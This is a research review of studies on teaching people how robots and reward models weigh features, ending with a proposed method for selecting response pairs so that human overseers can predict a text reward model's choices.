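Choosing revealing runs is worthwhile only if reading them helps people predict what the agent will do. Robotics researchers test this by asking people to predict the robot's behaviour in new situations, as Huang and colleagues did with their passengers. Most work on inspecting reward models produces an explanation or a list of biases without testing whether it helps people predict behaviour.

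A test of whether selected examples help needs a comparison group that sees random examples or none, because people can often predict a good reward model's choices without having learned anything about it. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 80 of 100 pairs. Someone who has seen no examples and picks the better answer each time gets about 80 right. If examples teach them half of the model's odd choices, their score rises only to about 90. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy separately on the pairs where the model disagrees with people.

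### Why ratings and simulated readers are weaker evidence

Asking people whether the material helped is easier than testing their predictions, but their answers may not show how much they learned. In pilots for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, participants often rated a quiz question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. An algorithm that picks informative examples would avoid those questions.

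Another shortcut is to have a language model do the predicting, as He and colleagues did for RewardExplainer. A correct prediction by a language model shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that a person would notice it, remember it and apply it to a new case. A simulated learner has the same weakness, and it updates its beliefs in whatever way the researchers assumed.

Predicting a model's behaviour is also only part of understanding it. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the real one, and tested them on people. The measures fell into two groups. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. A passenger who has learned that a car usually merges behind other cars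 may predict most merges without knowing which features the car trades off. Someone who wants to repair a reward model also needs to know the features.

### Describing the reward instead of showing behaviour

Examples may be unnecessary if someone can state the reward directly. Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanation techniques in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People understood the reward less and had to work harder when it had more features. Giving them the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features. The next best technique was abstraction, which groups related features, and it also reduced workload when rewards were complex.

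An overseer of a text reward model can't use the direct method, because nobody can make sense of 4,096 unnamed weights. Abstractions are more promising, but somebody has to choose them. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, let an algorithm do this. If X is the features, Y the reward and Z the grouping that a person sees, the algorithm maximises

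$$I(Y;Z) - c\, I(X;Z)$$

Here I(Y;Z) is the number of bits the grouping keeps about the reward, I(X;Z) is the number it keeps about the features, and c sets how heavily detail is penalised. Suppose a floor has eight equally common tile colours, four with a high reward and four with a low one. Listing all eight colours keeps three bits about the features, while two groups, "high" and "low", keep only one. Both keep the single bit about the reward, so the algorithm chooses the two groups.

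The researchers tested groupings of varying detail on people in two settings, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples. They calculated how much error each grouping left in the predicted reward. This error correlated with how well people knew the features in both settings, but with how well they knew the agent's policy only in the grid. The researchers point out that the colour setting used more complicated pictures. Calculating how informative an explanation is doesn't account for whether people can read the display.

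### Demonstrations that contradict what people expect

Huang and colleagues scored an example by how much it raised a learner's belief in the true weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also accounted for the path the learner would expect the robot to take. In a simplified version of their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, so the learner can infer that the mud penalty is at least twice the step penalty. The learner may then think that the robot avoids mud however long the detour. A good next demonstration shows the robot walking through the mud when going around would take four extra steps. Together, the two demonstrations show that the mud penalty is between two and four times the step penalty.

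To find such demonstrations, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It samples possible weights from a model of what the person currently believes.
2. For each sample and each available scene, it works out which path the person would expect.
3. It picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights when compared with those expected paths.
4. It updates the model of the person's beliefs and samples again.

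Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and dropped four as outliers. They told participants the reward features but not the weights. Each participant saw five to seven demonstrations from each of three robots, then drew the path each robot would take in six new scenes. The new algorithm chose the demonstrations for half of the participants. The group's earlier method, which compares the robot's path with versions that differ by one action, chose them for the other half.

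On easy tests, the new demonstrations led to fewer correct answers than the old ones (83 percent against 90). On hard tests, they led to more (44 percent against 37, p = 0.048). The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.49). People who saw the new demonstrations also reported more mental effort and replayed them more often, but didn't rate them significantly more informative.

Simulating a learner would not have revealed this pattern. In the researchers' model, every set of demonstrations left the same range of possible weights, so all the sets should have taught the same amount. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few new demonstrations may have been hard to grasp because they differed too much from what people expected.

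The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the choice of demonstrations. People got 86 percent of the easy tests right, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Lee and colleagues had predicted this order from the share of a person's remaining guesses about the reward weights that would lead to the correct path. People's confidence also fell as the tests got harder, though only loosely (a correlation of −0.36). The same measure would work for a reward model, using guesses about what the model favours instead of guesses about weights. Difficulty should be measured because surprising examples could appear harmful in a study with mostly easy pairs and helpful in one with mostly hard pairs.

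People's expectations vary, which makes it hard to choose an example that contradicts them. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) controlled for this by having participants memorise one rule for moving through a maze. About 98 percent could still apply it halfway through. Even so, explanations that referred to this rule had no inherent advantage over complete ones.

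### Showing people a wrong answer

Teachers sometimes ask students to correct a mistake in a worked solution. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tested this method for teaching people how two of the simulated robots behave. All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations and answered quiz questions about the same scenes. One group only predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Afterwards, all participants predicted the robot's path in new scenes, and 30 returned about a day later for another test.

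Neither addition significantly improved predictions, either immediately (p = 0.53) or later (p = 0.87). The thesis claims in its abstract that they improved retention, because the two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse. That difference was not significant (p = 0.59). The groups had 12 to 14 people at the start and as few as eight at the end, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

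Its wrong paths were the most common mistakes people had made on the same quiz in an earlier study. One frequent mistake was to assume that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps, so that the robot would cut through it. A researcher who wants a list of wrong guesses about a reward model could usefully do the same, by asking people to predict its choices and collecting their errors instead of inventing the guesses.

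The written explanations also give some support to the assumption that people reason backwards from behaviour to weights. Two coders sorted 363 of them, with moderate agreement. Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted better than the others. Two participants mostly copied what they had seen. The participants knew that the robot was weighing a few features, though, while readers of chatbot answers get no such hint.

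### Watching a mistake or hearing its cause

In a study by Merker and colleagues, twelve people moved a real robot arm by hand to teach it how to carry a mug. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of four goals, such as staying away from a laptop. Each person tried three conditions. In one, the robot just asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug the way that was best according to what it had learned. In the third, it said which feature it was uncertain about.

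The study measured how much people's corrections improved the robot's reward, not whether people could predict its behaviour. The normalised score rose by 0.021 after the spoken explanation, but fell by 0.016 after the demonstration and by 0.018 after the bare request. Most of this gap arose because the learning algorithm gave the feature named in the explanation extra weight, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without the extra weight, the score after an explanation fell by 0.017. When the weighting was the same in every condition, the differences were not significant.

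The clearer result is that, after watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature it was getting wrong, even though they knew all four goals. After hearing the feature's name, nearly all of them reported concentrating on it. One flawed path fits several explanations, just as one high-scoring text does.

But naming the feature was not enough either. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the mug as far away as possible, while others brought it closer than before to show a comfortable working distance. The researchers suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behaviour. People's preferences were split, with five preferring the explanation, five preferring watching and two preferring the bare request.

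### Explanations that language models rated highly

The best evidence here against using language models as stand-ins for human learners comes from Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. This is the same problem as choosing a revealing example, because the best test splits the remaining possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a four–four split gives one bit of information, while a one–seven split gives about 0.54.

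A computer program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. On two other tasks, the judges rated explanations from this pipeline above human-written templates, even though those templates had helped learners in earlier studies. The judges also gave high scores to some circuit explanations that ignored how the circuit was connected, so people had to check the best-scoring ones before using them.

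The trial had 144 participants after exclusions. Forty learned from practice with feedback alone, 62 also read the pipeline's explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and searches through an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations had circuit scores about one standard deviation higher than those given the pipeline's explanations or practice alone. The pipeline's explanations did no better than practice (p = 0.75). This was an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues think that the pipeline's explanations were too long and that the judges didn't penalise their length. If so, a judge's approval of a long account of a reward model's biases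 is weak evidence of what an overseer will learn from it.

### The missing test for reward models

None of the studies of text reward models described so far had people look at selected examples and then predict the model's choices on new pairs. The auditing games with human teams came closest, but those teams audited a policy, and nobody asked them to predict its next answer. We therefore don't yet know whether selected examples help people predict what a text reward model will do.

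Judging by the robot studies, an experiment to answer this question would have to be fairly large. If people answered 37 percent of hard pairs correctly with random examples and 44 percent with selected examples, as in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, researchers would need roughly 770 independent answers per group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 pairs per person, that is at least 39 people per group, and more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

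## Can the robot method be rebuilt with named text features?

The method of Huang and colleagues can't directly select examples for an experiment on explaining a reward model, because the numbers in the model's internal state have no names that an overseer could learn. Language models can propose names for attributes of text, though, so it should be possible to rebuild the method around those names. Researchers have built most parts of the version proposed below separately, mainly for other purposes, but apparently nobody has combined them to explain a reward model.

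1. A language model reads many pairs of responses and proposes attributes that might matter, such as length or agreement with the user. For each attribute, it also judges which of two responses has more of it.
2. A program lists possible rules. Each rule gives every attribute a weight and predicts that the response with the higher weighted total wins. These rules are the hypothesis set.
3. The reward model scores a large pool of response pairs, which replaces the robot's list of environments. The rule that predicts the most winners becomes the target.
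4. An algorithm works out, for every pair in the pool, how strongly a learner would believe in the target rule after seeing the pair and its winner. It shows the pair that leads to the strongest belief, updates the learner and repeats.
5. The algorithm adds pairs for any attribute that the overseer has seen only win or only lose.
6. The overseer predicts the reward model's choices on new pairs.

Step 3 has no counterpart in the robot method, because the researchers knew the car's weights exactly. The target rule here is only the best approximation to the reward model that the attributes allow.

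### Four rules and two pairs

Suppose there are three yes-or-no attributes, and the learner considers the four rules below equally likely. The reward model follows rule D. The first pair has a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, and both agree with the user equally. The second pair has a correct answer that contradicts the user and an equally long wrong answer that agrees.

| Rule | Correct | Long | Agrees | First pair's winner | Second pair's winner |
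|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Short, correct | Correct, disagreeing |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | Long, wrong | Correct, disagreeing |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | Short, correct | Wrong, agreeing |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | Long, wrong | Wrong, agreeing |

The reward model's highest-scoring text is a long, correct answer that agrees with the user. No text scores higher under any of the four rules, so an overseer who reads it learns nothing about which rule is true.

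In the first pair, the long, wrong answer wins. This rules out A and C and raises belief in D from 1/4 to 1/2. In the second pair, the agreeing answer wins, which rules out B and leaves only D.

Real readers make mistakes, and pairs often differ in more than one way. If the learner assumes that each pair points to the right rules nine times in ten, its belief in D rises from 0.25 to 0.45 after the first pair and to 0.81 after the second. Showing the first pair again would raise it only to 0.49, so the algorithm chooses the second pair.

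A single pair could do nearly as well if attributes come in degrees. The pair could be a correct answer and a wrong one that is 0.3 higher on the scales for length and agreeableness. The correct answer scores 1 under every rule. The wrong one scores 0 under A, 0.6 under B and C, and 1.2 under D, so it wins only under D. If it wins, an exact learner would be certain of D, and the learner who trusts pairs nine times in ten would give D a probability of 0.75.

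The algorithm would therefore show this pair first if the pool contained it. But to learn from it, a person would have to see that neither small advantage alone could have outweighed the mistake, while the two together just did. The driving study's exact learner also needed only one subtle scene, but people did worse with that scene than with several more distinct ones, so the two blunt pairs are probably better for human readers too.

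### Where the attributes could come from

In the example, somebody supplied the three attributes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) extracts them from preference data as written principles. A constitution is a short list of principles that a language model follows when it judges responses, and this method infers the list from the judgements. A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, along with the choice somebody made, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each of these principles to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither. The method keeps a principle if its votes match the recorded choices more often than they contradict them and it applies to at least 10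 percent of the pairs.

To check that the principles carry information, the researchers reversed the human choices in a standard dataset, so that a language model relying on its default judgments would do badly. GPT-4o alone matched 27 percent of the reversed choices. With principles extracted from 65 other pairs, it matched 66 percent. In a larger test, which used 324 pairs for extraction, it matched 34 percent without the principles and 61 percent with them. A short list of principles therefore captures many of the choices but misses more than a third.

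Single principles are much weaker. On about 5,100 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the overly long response applied to 97 percent of pairs and matched users' choices in 57 percent of those. The principle of choosing numbered lists applied to 45 percent and matched 62 percent. If each pair in the four-rule example were reliable only six times in ten, two pairs would raise the learner's belief in D to just 0.36. Rewritten pairs should be more reliable than these natural ones.

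Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from text embeddings instead of a language model's guesses. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs that activate it strongly. A smaller model then uses the name to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature, and the researchers drop the name if these judgements don't track the feature's activation.

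Across seven datasets, these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766, so the named features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. In one dataset, annotators also explained their choices. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

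Both methods need only pairs and choices, so an auditor could replace the human choices with a reward model's. However, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their pipeline might find features such as "long" and "agrees with the user", but an auditor would have to add "correct" separately, using questions with verified answers.

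*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closest to the set of hypotheses in step 2. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and scores the options on each. The researchers then find the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best predicts each score. They represent a person's preferences as one weight per named dimension.

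They tested whether named dimensions help a program learn from few choices. People made 20 choices between moral actions or between films, and a program predicted a held-out choice from the others. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most. This is good evidence that named dimensions can make a 4,096-dimensional problem learnable from a few comparisons, at least when the learner is a program.

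The result may not carry over to chatbot responses, which the researchers did not test with people. Fifteen named dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, captured only 6 percent of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the other domains. That figure probably understates how well these dimensions would work for a reward model, because it comes from comparing responses drawn at random from the whole collection. Much of the variation may come from differences in topic, which don't matter when both responses answer the same prompt.

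### Choosing pairs to fit a learner's beliefs

Recent work on machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows the answer should choose examples, supplies candidates for step 4. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited, Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein score each step e of a demonstration by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(e \mid R^*)}{\text{average of } P(e \mid R) \text{ over the learner's current guesses } R}$$

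Here R* is the true reward. A step scores highly if the true reward makes it likely and the learner's present guesses make it unlikely. For a learner who updates by Bayes' rule and whose guesses include R*, the ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which an example multiplies belief in R*. In the four-rule example, the first pair has a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises belief in R* from 0.25 to 0.45. The second pair has the same ratio and raises it to 0.81. A pair in which all four rules predict the same winner has a ratio of 1 and leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged.

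Huang and colleagues needed the true reward to be on a list of guesses. Choudhury and colleagues instead draw the guesses from a continuous range of rewards, though their method has so far run only in simulation, on a small grid with three goals. For text, it would remove the need to list every combination of weights, but it would still miss the true reward if the weights were on the wrong attributes.

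In Mirenzi and Admoni's *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2027), the teacher chooses ordered pairs, the same form as a reward model's choices. The paper shows that a teacher has an advantage because they already know the answer. A learner who picks their own questions can't know the result in advance, so each yes-or-no result gives at most one bit on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher can pick a pair whose result eliminates more than half, as the subtle pair above eliminates three rules out of four.

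In their simulations with 10 to 30 features, a learner that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6 pairs per feature to get close to the true weights, while a learner with an informed teacher needed about 0.8. At the teacher's rate, ten named attributes would take about eight pairs. However, the simulated teacher could use any imaginable pair, while a teacher working with text has to find or write a real one.

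The advantage shrinks when the teacher is wrong about what the learner already knows. Four simulated teachers who took turns, each unaware of the others' lessons, needed 1.1 pairs per feature. The same problem would arise if an overseer read about length bias between two sessions, because the algorithm would then waste pairs on length. Mirenzi and Admoni address this by having the learner report something it has learned. The best reports corrected the teacher's largest error and reduced the number of pairs per feature to about 0.95. Reports that just summarised the learner's beliefs helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

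Then 101 people taught a simulated robot to lay a table. The targeted reports improved what the robot finally learned, but the effects were small. Because people were the teachers, the study doesn't show how well people learn from pairs.

An overseer learning about a reward model couldn't calculate the most useful report, but they could easily predict the winner of the next pair before seeing it. The algorithm could use that prediction to update its estimate of what the overseer has concluded. It could also show them the estimate and let them change it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did something similar in the opposite direction, with a program that was learning about a person. After each choice, the program listed what it had inferred about the person's preferences. Letting people adjust the strength of each inference raised the program's accuracy by a further 2.3 points for moral dilemmas and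 2.6 for films.

### When the true rule is missing

A wrong answer wins in both pairs of the four-rule example, a flaw that the algorithm can't detect. Suppose a fifth rule, E, has weights (−1, 2, 2), so that it penalises correct answers. E predicts both results as well as D does. A learner who considers all five rules and treats each pair as 90 percent reliable would assign 45 percent probability to each of D and E.

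A third pair would settle this, with a correct and a wrong answer that are equally long and equally agreeable. The correct answer wins, and belief in D rises to 74 percent. With only the original four rules, the algorithm would never show this pair because all four predict the same winner. Step 5 would add it because the overseer has only seen correct answers lose. An overseer who sees only wrong answers win could easily arrive at rule E even if no one had listed it, much as one-sided examples misled the passengers.

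Coverage can't help if the missing rule involves an attribute that nobody named. Missing attributes are easier to detect in a reward model than in people. Human choices are noisy, so researchers can't tell how much of an attribute list's error comes from missing attributes. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so a complete rule would predict every choice. If the target rule predicts only 80 percent of the winners in held-out pairs, it is missing something. An auditor could give a language model the mispredicted pairs with the largest score gaps and ask for attributes that might explain them.

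The auditor can also test a suspected attribute on new text, which researchers with a fixed dataset of human choices cannot do. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that the principles in them may not be the reasons people chose as they did. An auditor could write a pair of responses on which two such constitutions disagree and see which response the reward model scores higher.

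The algorithm will avoid pairs that contradict the target rule because they lower belief in it, and this hides the gap from the overseer. If a rule matches the reward model on 80 percent of pairs, ten random pairs would all fit the rule only about 11 percent of the time, but ten selected pairs usually would. The robot method avoided this problem because its car always followed its weights. For a reward model, the overseer should see the rule's accuracy next to the examples, and probably one or two exceptions as well.

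### Attributes that interact, and rules that change with the prompt

A weighted sum assumes that each attribute adds the same amount regardless of the others. Suppose instead that a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 2 more for length, but only if the answer is correct. In the first pair, the short, correct answer wins 1 to 0. The learner infers that length doesn't matter, although a long, correct answer would beat a short, correct one by 2 points.

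To catch this, the algorithm would have to test length separately among correct answers and among wrong ones. Ten attributes form 45 such combinations. Giving each combination its own weight, with three possible values per weight, raises the number of rules from 59,049 to about 10²⁶, far too many to list. It is more practical to add a combination only when the simple rules mispredict many answer pairs of one kind.

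Rules can also change with the prompt, which is why Wang and colleagues searched for biases one topic at a time. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters tended to prefer informal language, while annotators in a dataset of conversations about values tended to dislike it. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability cut a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of those annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they disliked the mentions because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The rule "penalises sustainability" would fit that data but probably fail on questions about the environment.

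Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, offer a partial solution. They prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can still leave the reward ambiguous. Their algorithm therefore first picks a set of environments that reveal different things about the weights, then picks feedback within them. In their simulations, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. An algorithm for text could choose topics first, then pairs within them.

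The robot method assumes that the same weights hold in every environment and only their visible effects differ. That would cover a reward model whose penalty for flattery shows up only when users state opinions, but not one that rewards lists in one topic and ignores them in another. If the rule changes with the topic, the overseer has to learn it separately for each topic. In the four-rule example, covering twenty topics with two pairs each would take forty pairs, so an overseer with time for only ten pairs would have to concentrate on the topics where the policy will be used most.

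Topics also differ in which attributes the pool can test. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. In one, responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model wrote four responses meant to express different values, and these differed mostly in content. Whoever generates the pool therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, which of the reward model's preferences an overseer can learn about.

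### Errors in the names

Every later step depends on the names from step 1. Suppose the judge for "long" is right about only 70 percent of pairs because it often responds to headings instead. Two pairs then raise the overseer's belief in D to 0.49, and getting past 0.81 takes six pairs, three versions of each of the two. Extra pairs help only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge consistently confuses length with headings, extra pairs make the overseer more confident in the wrong rule.

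Existing checks would catch some of these errors. Movva and colleagues test each name on new pairs, but another language model does the judging, so a misreading shared by both models would go undetected. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one language model both to name the dimensions and to score responses on them, and they acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit its biases. The model's scores for "depth" may fit its own reading of the word but not an overseer's.

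In experiments by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote principles for the reversed choices and then followed them fairly well, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing with the same principles. A human overseer may also apply a principle differently from the model that wrote it. Before choosing any pairs, an auditor could give several people the name of each attribute, ask them which of two responses has more of it, and drop the names on which they disagree with the judge.

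The selected pairs offer some protection, because the overseer sees the texts as well as the feature names. An overseer who reads that the long answer won may notice that every long answer so far has also had headings. They could then ask for a long answer without headings, and the reward model would score it immediately.
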